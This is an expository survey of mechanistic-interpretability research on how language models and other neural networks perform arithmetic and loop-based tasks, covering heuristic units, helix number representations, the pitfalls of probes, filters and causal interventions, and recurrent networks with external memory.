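Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models do arithmetic, focusing on Llama3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. They used short problems such as 226 − 68, with operands and answers up to 1,000, because the model reads each of these numbers as one token.

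The researchers first found the circuit by replacing the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measuring how much the answer's probability changed. A few attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between positions, copied the operands and the operator to the end of the problem, where the later layers worked out the answer. A probe could read the answer accurately only from layer 16 onwards. The circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, and a given operation needed only about 200 units, or 1.5%, in each of its later layers.

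Many of these units were heuristics. One unit in layer 24 was highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that interval. Others responded to an operand in a certain range or to an even first operand. An automatic test assigned 91% of the 3,200 important units for each operation to at least one type of heuristic.

Suppose one unit boosts answers from 150 to 180, a second boosts even answers, a third boosts answers that end in 8, and a fourth boosts answers from 140 to 165. For 226 − 68, 158 is the only answer that all four boost. The network can therefore reach 158 without any one unit computing it or borrowing from another column.

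Two experiments tested whether the model depends on these rules. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all units of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that matched that type's rule, and by less on other problems. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off units from several rules that applied to the same problem. In the open model Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such units per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Switching off randomly chosen important units reduced accuracy much less.

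The rules were already the main source of right answers in the earliest Pythia checkpoint that could do arithmetic well, and training gradually added more of them. Unlike rotation in grokking, they did not replace an earlier method.

The model's failures are consistent with this account. On average, problems it got wrong matched slightly more rules than problems it got right, but those rules gave the right answer less total support. Column addition would fail differently, because each missing or incorrect unit rule would affect a specific set of sums.

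Nikankin and colleagues sorted the units into types that people can recognise, and a unit needed only a 60% overlap with a type's pattern to be included. Some of the apparent variety could therefore come from the categories they chose. A few months later, another study described two of the same models as much more orderly.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on adding two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums right. They found that the models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix. The number 57, for example, is a little over halfway along the line, seven tenths of the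 way around the circle for 10, and on the odd side of the circle for 2.

To check that GPT-J uses this structure, researchers gave it a problem with the wrong first operand and replaced the activity for that operand with an artificial version of the activity for the right one. They measured how much the score of the right answer rose.

| Replacement for the first operand's activity | Largest rise in the right answer's score |
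|---|---|
| The real activity for the right operand | 8.34 |
| Its position on the helix | 7.21 |
| Its position on the circles only | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the activity varies most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix uses only nine numbers per operand, yet it reproduced most of the effect of the full activity. Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the end of the problem, layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for *a* + *b*, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They conclude that the model adds by rotation, much like the small networks trained on modular addition. However, they could not isolate the addition itself, the step that combines the two helices into one.

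GPT-J's mistakes support part of this account. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The model's scores for possible answers rose and fell with a period of ten, so it tended to give high scores to the numbers 10 above and below the right answer too. Missed carries were probably not the cause, because the units digits were no more likely to add up to ten or more when the answer was 10 too low.

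The helix and the heuristics are probably two descriptions of much the same activity. A unit that reads the circle for 10 responds to a last digit, and a unit that reads the line or the circle for 100 responds to a range of values. Formulas based on the helix reproduced about 75% of the performance of GPT-J's most important units. The two studies reach different conclusions about whether the pieces form one algorithm, and the evidence for a single algorithm is incomplete because the combining step has not been identified. The helix also fits some other tasks less well, and for multiplying by 1.5 it was clearly worse than the nine general directions. In Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, the helix for *a* + *b* mattered less than in the other two, so that model may use additional methods.

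### A rough sum and a last digit

Researchers at Anthropic found that a language model splits up 36 + 59 in a simpler way. In *Circuit Tracing*, they replaced parts of the model with more interpretable units, called features, and graphed how the features affect one another. In the graph for this sum, some features represent a total of about 92. Others work like entries in a small table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which gives a last digit of 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

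The table of last digits contains the same facts as the unit rules for column addition without an incoming carry. But the tens digit comes from the estimate, so the model does not need to carry. This works only if the estimate is off by less than 5. With a larger error, the number nearest the estimate with the right last digit is 10 too high or too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw this kind of mistake most often in GPT-J.

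### What these methods predict for unfamiliar numbers

A rough sum and a last digit are not enough for long numbers. An estimate within 5 of the right answer can be off by about 5% for a sum near 100, but by only 0.0005% for a sum near a million. Without further rules for the middle digits, the model would often get them wrong while getting the first and last right. Rules tied to ranges have a similar limit. A unit that favours answers from 150 to 180 does not help with 4,158, so a model needs new units for every new range.

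GPT-J's internal activity also changes abruptly at 100, even though it reads each number up to 361 as a single token. Along the direction in which the activity varies most, the numbers from 0 to 99 lie close to a straight line, followed by a jump. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the model represents three-digit numbers separately, so its skill with smaller operands may not carry over to larger ones.

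GPT-J doesn't seem to have a single, very accurate number line, which would avoid these limits. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a line closely fitted GPT-J's activity for the numbers from 0 to 99 (R² = 0.997). But when they added numbers by adding their positions on the line, they got the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with over 80% for the model itself. The circles appear to correct small errors in the line.

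None of these experiments tested an unseen operand, since every number up to 99 presumably occurs many times in the models' training text. Kantamneni and Tegmark predicted the positions of 20% of the numbers after leaving them out of the helix fit, but they did not leave them out of the model's training. The open models date from 2021 to 2024, and both groups warn that models that read each digit separately may work differently.

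### A task with loops

A network may also learn most of an algorithm without learning how long to run it. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied this with a task they call the long Collatz step, which starts with an odd number *n* and has two loops. The first loop replaces *n* with (3*n* + 1)/2 until it is even, and the second halves it until it is odd again. From 7, the first loop gives 11, 17 and 26, and the second gives the answer, 13.

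Call the number of repetitions *k* in the first loop and *k*′ in the second. The result is

((3/2)<sup>*k*</sup>(*n* + 1) − 1) / 2<sup>*k*′</sup>.

For 7, *k* is 3 and *k*′ is 1, which gives (27 − 1)/2 = 13. With both loop lengths fixed, the formula is simple and its graph is a straight line. The difficulty is that *k* and *k*′ depend on *n*.

Researchers trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers below 10<sup>12</sup>. There are 500 billion such numbers, so the models had seen almost none of the test numbers in training, though all of them fell within the range of the training numbers.

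| Base | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16, 24 and 32 | 99.7% |
| 10 | between 95% and 99% |
| 9, 15 and 17 | about 82% |
| 21 and 27 | about 71% |
| 5 and 13 | about 56% |
| 11 | 37% |
| 3 | 25% |

Accuracies clustered around a few levels and jumped from one level to the next during training. Each jump came when a network learned a new combination of loop lengths. It then got almost every number with that combination right, but almost none of the numbers with combinations it hadn't yet learned.

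| Combinations (*k*, *k*′) learned so far | Share of all odd numbers |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 25% |
| and (2, 1) | 37.5% |
| and (1, 2), (3, 1) | 56.25% |
| and (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 71.9% |

The order was the same in every base. Charton and Narayanan proved that the last *k* + *k*′ + 1 binary digits of a number determine its loop lengths, so fewer digits are needed when the loops are short. For instance, the numbers with *k* = *k*′ = 1 are those whose binary form ends in 001. This explains why the networks did best in bases divisible by a high power of 2, where the last few digits determine many binary digits.

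It is harder to explain how the networks with odd bases learned anything, because in an odd base every digit of a number affects its last binary digits. Charton and Narayanan suspected that these networks convert the number to binary first. But when they trained separate networks to convert between bases, nearly all of them failed unless one base was a power or multiple of the other. How the odd-base networks sort numbers by their binary endings is still unknown.

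### Right formula, wrong number of repetitions

The wrong answers were also regular. Charton and Narayanan found that in over 90% of failures, the network did the right calculation but with the wrong loop lengths. For example, a network in base 27 had learned *k* = 1 with *k*′ up to 3. From 53, the first loop gives 80, and four halvings give 5. A network that halves at most three times stops at 10, double the right answer. In most odd bases, about 70% of all errors were the right answer multiplied by 2, 4 or another small power of two.

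When the first loop was too long, the networks usually answered as if *k* were the largest value they had learned and *k*′ were 1. In base 26, this pattern accounted for 82% of the errors left after removing those close to a power of two.

For the even bases, "right calculation" is only roughly accurate. In base 26, only 328 of 10,675 errors were exactly a power of two times the right answer, while 6,004 were within 0.1% of such a multiple. Charton and Narayanan trace the small differences to the training answers, which are all odd. In an even base the last digit shows whether a number is odd, so the network ends its answer in an odd digit even when its mistaken loop length leads to an even number. The networks had learned to approximate the formula and, separately, to end answers in an odd digit.

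The loop lengths were easier to learn on their own only in some bases. Networks trained to predict just *k* and *k*′ scored 100% in bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, where the binary digits are easy to read off. Networks using odd bases always answered 1 and 1, which is right 25% of the time, and never improved. Charton and Narayanan think the networks get stuck on this answer because it gets at least one of the two lengths right for 75% of numbers, and small changes to the weights hardly improve on it.

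The fixed order could also reflect how common each combination is, since each extra repetition halves the number of examples. To test this, the researchers made long first loops more common in training. Networks in bases 24 and 48 then reached 100%, so the rarity of long loops probably held back some of the best networks. But in odd bases, accuracy dropped to almost zero. Those networks seem to need many easy cases before they can learn harder ones. By contrast, a more even mix of examples had helped Charton's greatest-common-divisor networks.

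These networks work more like a procedure than a table of answers, since one formula gives the right answer for billions of numbers they never saw. But they have no general rule for when to stop. A program repeats a loop until a test fails, whereas these networks select from a list of loop lengths, each of which they have to learn in training. Charton and Narayanan also conclude that the models have not learned an algorithm valid for all inputs.

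Whether a network gets an unseen number right therefore depends much less on the number's size than on its last binary digits. For example, 999,999,999,997 and 999,999,997,951 are both close to the top of the training range. The first number needs one repetition of the first loop and two of the second loop, a combination nearly all the networks had learned. The second number needs eleven repetitions of the first loop. The base-24 network was right on 99.7% of random numbers but failed on every test number with a first loop that long. All the test numbers were below 10<sup>12</sup>, so the experiments don't show whether the formulas also hold for larger ones.

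## How internal tests can mistake a table for a procedure

Examining a network's internal activity avoids some of the problems of judging it by its answers, but the analyst has to decide which quantity to look for, how to read it and what counts as a match. These decisions can bring in knowledge of addition that the network lacks, so a table of stored answers can pass a test for a procedure.

### What a table and a procedure predict

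Suppose a network adds numbers from 0 to 99, and an analyst wants to know whether it carries from the units to the tens.

| Test | If it memorised the sums | If it adds by columns |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the carry | the carry may or may not be readable | the carry is readable before the tens digit |
| Remove the carry from the activity | no effect | the tens digit suffers, the units digit does not |
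| Insert the carry from another sum | no effect, or an unrelated answer | the answer changes by exactly 10 |
| Extract a circuit | different sums may need different parts | the same parts serve every sum |

A probe can find a carry that the network never computes. If the network's activity encodes the units digits of 47 + 58 as magnitudes, a linear probe can add 7 and 8 and check whether the total exceeds 9.5. It reports the carry correctly, but only the probe has done the addition. A linear probe can also miss a carry that the network uses, if the network represents it non-linearly. A more flexible probe might find that carry, but it might equally memorise which activity goes with which carry. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists several proposed remedies, such as controlling for how much a probe can memorise, and notes that the debate was never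 settled.

Finding the final answer in a network's activations is even weaker evidence of a procedure, because a network that retrieves the answer from a table must also represent it before giving it. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer from Llama3-8B's later layers, but those layers turned out to be combining heuristics.

A good check is to run the same probe on a network that has only memorised. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* did this for addition modulo 113. It fitted new linear decoders to the networks' activity on training pairs and tested them on unseen pairs. Accuracy was at most 0.23% in untrained networks and at most 1.12% in networks that had memorised the training sums, but at least 99.40% after grokking. The decoders were therefore not doing the addition themselves. This does not show how the grokked networks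 computed the sum.

Removing information tests whether the network uses it. If the answers get worse, the network depended on something in the removed activity, but perhaps not on the quantity the analyst had in mind. If they don't, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. The result can also depend on whether the analyst sets units to zero or replaces their activity with activity from another input (resampling). *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that the two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons in a language model. If later layers never normally receive a zero from a unit, setting it to zero can make the unit look essential when it isn't.

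### A table that passes because the filter adds

Networks that add by rotation represent the sum as waves that depend only on *a* + *b*. To test whether these waves are enough, an analyst can filter out everything else and measure the accuracy of what remains. High accuracy is particularly easy to misread as showing that the network has learned to add.

The filter itself makes this conclusion unsafe. A wave such as cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b*)/*p*), where *p* is the modulus, has the same value for every pair with the same sum. All the other waves average to zero over those pairs. Keeping only the waves in *a* + *b*, together with the constant part, is therefore the same as replacing each output *h*(*a*, *b*) by its average over all pairs with that sum:

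filtered *h*(*a*, *b*) = (1/*p*) × [*h*(*a*, *b*) + *h*(*a* + 1, *b* − 1) + … + *h*(*a* + *p* − 1, *b* − *p* + 1)],

with all operands taken modulo *p*. Adding a number to one operand and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged. To form this average, the filter has to group the pairs by their sums, which is the very thing the network was supposed to have learned.

For example, a table might store eight of the 25 possible pairs of numbers modulo 5. For a stored pair, it gives the right answer a score of 1 and the other four a score of 0. For any other pair, it gives all five answers a score of 0.

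| Sum modulo 5 | Stored pairs | Unseen pairs | Filtered score of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0+0, 2+3 | 1+4, 3+2, 4+1 | 2/5 |
| 1 | 3+3 | 0+1, 1+0, 2+4, 4+2 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1+1, 4+3 | 0+2, 2+0, 3+4 | 2/5 |
| 3 | 1+2 | 0+3, 2+1, 3+0, 4+4 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 0+4, 2+2 | 1+3, 3+1, 4+0 | 2/5 |

The table has nothing stored for 4 + 2, which is 1 modulo 5. The filter averages the table's scores for 4 + 2 with those for the other pairs that sum to 1, which are 0 + 1, 1 + 0, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3. The table stores only 3 + 3 of these, so the answer 1 gets a score of 1/5 and every other answer gets 0. The filtered table gets all 17 unseen pairs right in this way, because each possible sum has at least one stored pair. Without the filter, all five scores tie on every unseen pair. If ties go to the smallest number, the table answers 0 for all the unseen pairs and gets three right.

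The stored answers don't have to be sums. If the table swapped the labels 1 and 3 throughout, it would store 3 for 3 + 3, and the filter would extend that answer to 4 + 2. The table supplies one label for each group of pairs, and the filter determines which pairs belong to the group.

The same control works at full size, with modulus 113. The table stored 3,830 pairs, about 34 for each sum, and the other 8,939 were unseen. The chance that a random split leaves some sum without a stored pair is below 3 in 10<sup>16</sup>. On five different splits, filtering raised the table's accuracy on unseen pairs from chance to 100%.

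At step 3,000 of one training run, a network scored 0.30% on unseen pairs, but its filtered accuracy over all pairs was 95.14%. The table produces the same contrast with no method of adding, so these scores don't by themselves show that the network could already add and that memorised sums were obscuring the result.

Keeping fewer waves does not solve the problem. Suppose the table gives each stored answer a score of *p*/*n*, where *n* is the number of stored pairs with that sum. In the small example, 3 + 3 gets a score of 5, while 0 + 0 and 2 + 3 get 2.5 each. If the filter keeps just one frequency *k* and the constant part, the answer *c* gets the score

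(1 + 2cos(2π*k*(*s* − *c*)/*p*))/*p*,

where *s* is the right answer. This is largest when *c* equals *s*. With modulus 5 and *k* = 1, the right answer gets 0.6, its two neighbours get 0.32 and the other two get −0.12. With modulus 113, every one of the 56 possible frequencies gave 100% on all five splits.

Two other measurements distinguish trained networks from these tables. The first uses the filter to remove the waves instead of keeping them. A table still gets every stored pair right and every unseen pair wrong, scoring 30% overall. The trained addition networks fell to about 1.5% or less, so even their answers to the training sums depended on the waves. The second measurement averages only over unseen pairs, excluding the pair being tested. The plain table then has only zeros to average, but five trained networks, examined one update before they collapsed, still scored between 98.18%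 and 100%. Their activity on unseen pairs therefore contained information about the sum, although the analyst still did the grouping. Nanda and colleagues' case for rotation also used the network's weights, which this filter does not affect.

### Interventions that can fit any algorithm

Causal interventions may seem safer because they change what the network does. To test for a carry, an analyst runs the network on 47 + 58, copies the activity that supposedly represents the carry, and inserts it while the network processes 42 + 31. If the network adds by columns, its answer should change from 73 to 83. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

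A network may spread a carry over many units, so analysts train an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges a layer's activity to put the carry in a few chosen places. They make the swap there and then convert the activity back.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak conditions this test matches every algorithm for a task to every network that solves the task. The most important condition is that each input produces a different internal state in every layer. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from that state, compute the carry, and output a new state that makes the later layers give the required answer. The network can therefore pass the test without computing the carry itself.

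Maps of this kind can also be learned. In one experiment, language models had to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Models with random weights cannot do this, yet Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map that matched such models to a simple algorithm in 100% of the test swaps. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, and its score rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

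Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes the test informative again, but it can also cause the test to miss a real procedure. Sutter and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on the number helix as part of the evidence that networks represent some information nonlinearly. Researchers have no agreed way to choose how flexible the map should be, but fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network at least shows how much of the score the map can produce by itself. Since the theorem does not guarantee that a map works on unseen inputs, an analyst could also fit it on small operands and test it on larger ones.

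### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuit extraction looks for a small part of the network that can do the task while the rest is disabled. Nikankin and colleagues selected and tested their circuit only on problems that the model answered correctly. It scored 96%, although it worked by heuristics. A high score like this shows that the circuit includes most of the parts that matter for those problems, but not whether those parts implement a table, a set of heuristics or a procedure.

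The circuit a test finds may not be the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR for two inputs, then checked every possible circuit. They found 85 that worked perfectly, each with an average of 536 consistent interpretations in terms of simple logic gates. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect matches in the same network, including some for both algorithms. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. These networks were tiny, but the result is a reason not to treat a perfect match as proof that a network uses one particular algorithm.

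In larger models, different circuits can be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a token from earlier in the text. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens helped almost as much with common ones. Repeating the extraction under the same conditions also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three attempts.

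Makou and colleagues then tested whether their method could distinguish two mechanisms that were different. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. After the other, it had to ignore the text and answer from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads impaired copying but not answering from the table, while disabling the other main type of component did the reverse.

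| Comparison, averaged over the six networks | Overlap in connections | Benefit that carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated extractions for the same rule | 0.79 | almost all |
| Copying compared with the table | 0.21 | none |

This is the most direct evidence that circuit methods can distinguish a rule from a table. But the method relies on comparison, and the experimenters knew which rule each problem required. An analyst studying an adding network lacks that information, but could still extract one circuit from training sums and another from unseen sums, then test each on the other set. If the circuits did not transfer, that would suggest the network handles stored sums differently from unseen ones.

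The details of the test can change the result. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component, including those that the extraction rejected. For the circuits that Makou and colleagues studied, this raised the measured accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) made the same kind of functional comparison and found that its circuits were not interchangeable, so interchangeability is not universal either.

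### Shifting every counter by the same amount

He and Wu offer a test of whether a network uses a coordinate, such as the actual value of a position or counter. They add the same amount to every counter, including the value counters reset to, and count how many answers change.

The counter method for reversing a string passes this test. If it records a symbol when the counter reads 3, and the analyst adds 100 to every reading, the recorded reading and the later one both become 103 and still match. An adder with separate rules for each column would fail, because column 1 would become column 101, for which it has no rules.

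The test needs only short inputs. He and Wu trained networks on up to 40 symbols, with the number of the current step as an extra input. They then shifted that number by up to 460 on inputs of 31 to 40 symbols. In reversal, duplication and stack tasks, at most 0.05% of the answers changed, and the networks were exact at length 500. In modular arithmetic, 33% to 55% of the answers changed, and accuracy at length 500 was only 29% to 67%. These networks had used the step number, although modular arithmetic doesn't require it.

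Shifting two readings by the same amount leaves the distance between them unchanged, so the test should miss a network that relies on distances. This matters because when He and Wu let their networks match readings approximately, accuracy at length 500 fell to between 48% and 71% on the tasks that require memory. A table of answers that uses no counter would also pass. He and Wu had built the counters themselves, so they knew what to shift. In an ordinary transformer, the nearest equivalent is to move the whole problem along the text. If the model has a separate code for each position, the new positions may be untrained, and the model would fail the test for that reason alone.

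### Whether similar circuits predict accuracy elsewhere

A network that uses the same circuit under different conditions might be expected to keep working under new ones. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with image classifiers in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data). They extracted a circuit for each kind of object in each style of picture, such as one for dogs in photographs and another for dogs in paintings. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same object in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different objects.

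Banerjee and colleagues computed their circuit-stability score for 48 classifiers trained on three styles and compared the ranking with accuracy on a fourth. The rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14 for three measures of similarity in activity. On two larger image collections it was 0.82 and 0.79. Accuracy on images in the training styles, which takes very little computation to measure, gave correlations of 0.73, 0.68 and 0.62 on the three collections, so the improvement is useful but modest. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a classifier with perfect accuracy in every style must have stable circuits. For imperfect classifiers, they assume that the score rises with accuracy and check this on their data.

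The result may not apply to unseen numbers. The transformers that ignored the thousands digit should have almost identical circuits for three-digit and four-digit sums, but they got the four-digit sums wrong. A stable circuit shows only that a network does the same calculation in both cases, and that calculation may be right in only one of them.

### Tracing a skill to its training examples

Another approach is to trace which training examples an answer depends on. If a network memorised 42 + 57, its answer should depend heavily on that example or a few similar ones. An answer produced by learned unit rules should instead depend on many sums that share those rules.

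In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably such dependence can be measured. They trained language models from scratch on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The training arithmetic contained single operations and problems that multiplied first and then added. The test problems instead added first and then multiplied, as in (7 + 45) × 3 = 156. The larger model solved all 200 test problems.

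The tracing method follows the effect of each training step backwards to score each block of text, estimating how the loss on the test problems would change if training had left that block out. Over a smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in this calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and nearly half the scores overflowed. When the researchers limited this growth, the scores still predicted the results of retraining little better than chance. Across 100 training steps of the larger model, however, predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of at least 0.86.

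Even these scores depended on the particular run. When the researchers changed the random seed, batch size or training method, the new rankings of individual blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the originals. So a list of the examples "behind" an answer describes one training run, not the skill in general. Patterns across types of data were more stable. When the researchers deleted the worked examples from a stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. It solved 126 after they deleted simple arithmetic facts. However, the worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them for the layout as well as the arithmetic. The model was also accurate only within the range of numbers it was trained on.

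*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces individual components inside a network to training examples, then changes those examples to see whether the components still form. Applied to arithmetic, this method could show whether a component that handles 7 + 8 depends on many different training sums or only a few.

### Which tests to combine

Two tests support each other best when they can go wrong for different reasons. For example, a successful swap inside the training range gives little evidence of how the network handles larger numbers, and a correct answer to a larger sum doesn't show how the network found it.

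| Test | What it can establish alone | What it leaves open | Test that helps to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | the network does more than retrieve stored pairs | estimates from similar sums | held-out region |
| Held-out region | the network can answer without close neighbours | a smooth fit, or missing unit rules | larger operands, and a rule-based program on the same split |
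| Larger or longer operands | the method works as far as the test goes | why a network fails | error patterns |
| Error patterns | which wrong rule fits the answers | other calculations with the same errors | causal intervention |
| Probe | the information is readable | whether the network uses it | removal of that information |
| Removal of information | the answers depend on that activity | what the activity represents | swap between problems |
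| Swap with a restricted map | the activity has the predicted effect on the tested problems | other algorithms that also fit | larger operands |
| Circuit extraction | some parts are enough for the tested problems | how those parts work | transfer to other problems |
| Common shift | whether answers depend on a counter's actual value | use of distances, or a table without counters | longer inputs |
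| Tracing to training data | which data affect the skill in one run | whether they teach arithmetic or format | deletion and retraining with a different test format |

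## Networks that apply one learned step repeatedly

An ordinary transformer has separate weights for each layer, while a network that reuses one set of weights can take as many steps as a problem needs. A larger operand then requires more repetitions of the same step, but no untrained weights.

### Binary addition with a carry

At each step, a recurrent network combines the next item of its input with its state, a list of numbers kept from the previous step, and produces an output and a new state. For binary addition, an item can be one column, with a digit from each operand, and the state only has to hold the carry. If *t* is the total of the two digits and the incoming carry, then

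new carry = max(0, *t* − 1) − max(0, *t* − 2), and digit = *t* − 2 × new carry.

A few ReLU units can compute both exactly. For 1011 + 0110, which is 11 + 6, the step runs five times.

| Column, from the right | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
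| 5 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 10001, or 17. A sum of two 200-digit numbers would use the same eight unit rules. Sharing the weights also makes training more efficient, since a sum with twenty columns trains the step twenty times. A rule learned in one column then works in all of them. GPT-2 apparently failed to transfer rules between columns in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

Small errors can build up, though. Suppose training leaves the step slightly wrong, so that it passes on each carry at 98% of its value. A column whose digits are 1 and 0 passes any incoming carry to the next column. After 35 such columns in a row, the carry has shrunk to 0.49, which rounds to 0. Tests on twenty-column sums would miss the fault, because the carry would still be at 0.67, which rounds to 1. A step that resets every carry to exactly 0 or 1 avoids the problem.

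Repeating a learned step helps a network solve longer problems, but it doesn't help the step handle values that were absent from its training. Column addition of two numbers avoids this problem because the carry is always 0 or 1, however long the numbers are. The problem can arise when a network adds a list of single digits and keeps the running total as its state. If the training lists have at most five digits, the total never exceeds 45 in training, but a list of twenty digits can bring it to 180. Each step adds the next digit to the total, so on longer lists the step can receive totals above 45, and repeating it only makes them larger.

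### Early systems

*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists the Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in 2016, among the networks that learn a repeated update. It applies one small set of weights to the whole problem at once, and repeats this more times for longer problems. Neural programmer-interpreters, from the same period, learned from traces of a program's steps as well as its answers. A later recursive version could call the same learned routine on the remaining columns of a sum, so every call dealt with a familiar kind of problem. But someone had to supply the traces, just as Yan and colleagues had to build the repetition into their sorting network.

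### Training on 40 symbols and testing on 500

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues asked which networks learn a repeatable step from questions and answers alone. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with inputs of 1 to 40 symbols, then tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. A 500-symbol addition problem can hold two binary numbers of about 250 digits each, so the addition task also tested the models on numbers far larger than those in training.

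The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the kind of memory they require. Some need only a fixed number of states, while others need a stack, which returns the most recent entry first, or a tape, on which every entry is accessible. Delétang and colleagues therefore compared a plain recurrent network with versions that had a stack or a tape attached. They also tested a transformer and an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates let it retain information and count.

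The scores are the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the test lengths, for the best of ten seeds. Guessing scores 20% on sorting and the two modular tasks, and 50% on the others.

| Task | Recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a symbol occurs an even number of times | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, no brackets | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 24.2 |
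| Reversing a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, with brackets | 41.3 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 |
| Writing a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 54.3 |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Sorting | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

The plain recurrent network failed at addition because this test presented the whole first number before the second. The network had to remember every digit of the first number, and a state of fixed size can't hold a number of unlimited length. In the worked example, the digits arrived in pairs, so remembering a single carry was enough. A stack doesn't solve this problem, because both numbers began with their units digits. When the second number's units digit arrived, the matching digit was at the bottom of the stack.

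External memory lets the stored information grow with the input while the rule stays the same size. The networks that succeeded often used this memory as a programmer would. On reversal, the network with a stack stored the symbols as they arrived and then removed them one by one. On arithmetic with brackets, it stored the current result at each opening bracket and retrieved it at the closing one. In the plain recurrent network that tracked whether a symbol occurred an even number of times, the internal states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the answer so far and the last symbol.

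Some of the tape network's success was due to its design. It could jump along the tape by exactly the length of the input, which took it from the end of a stored string to the beginning. It also had extra blank steps in which to work. It still failed at multiplication. The number of digit products in long multiplication grows with the square of the length, but the network took only about one step per symbol.

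The transformer's failures probably have another cause. Delétang and colleagues tested five ways of encoding position, and they suspect the transformer fails because longer inputs produce position information it has never received. On string reversal, the activity in its first layer looked similar for inputs of 40 and 50 symbols, but completely different for inputs of 150.

Reporting the best of ten seeds is a good way to find out whether a design can learn a task at all, but it gives little information about how reliably the design does so. When a design fails, suitable weights may still exist that this training did not find.

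### A designed memory with a learned controller

He and Wu used the same 15 tasks to test a machine based on their theorem about which learners a finite set of examples can determine. They designed its memory by hand, and training adjusted only the controller, a recurrent network with 256 units. At each step the controller writes a record and moves three counters. As in their counter method for reversing a string, the controller finds earlier records by matching counter values but never receives those values.

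The researchers trained three seeds per task on inputs of up to 40 symbols and gave each up to six attempts. A run counted as fitted if it reached 99% accuracy on new inputs of 31 to 40 symbols, and as extrapolating if it averaged 99% on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols.

| Network | Runs that fitted | Of these, runs that extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with designed memory | 30 | 27 |
| LSTM | 19 | 12 |
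| Transformer | 19 | 0 |

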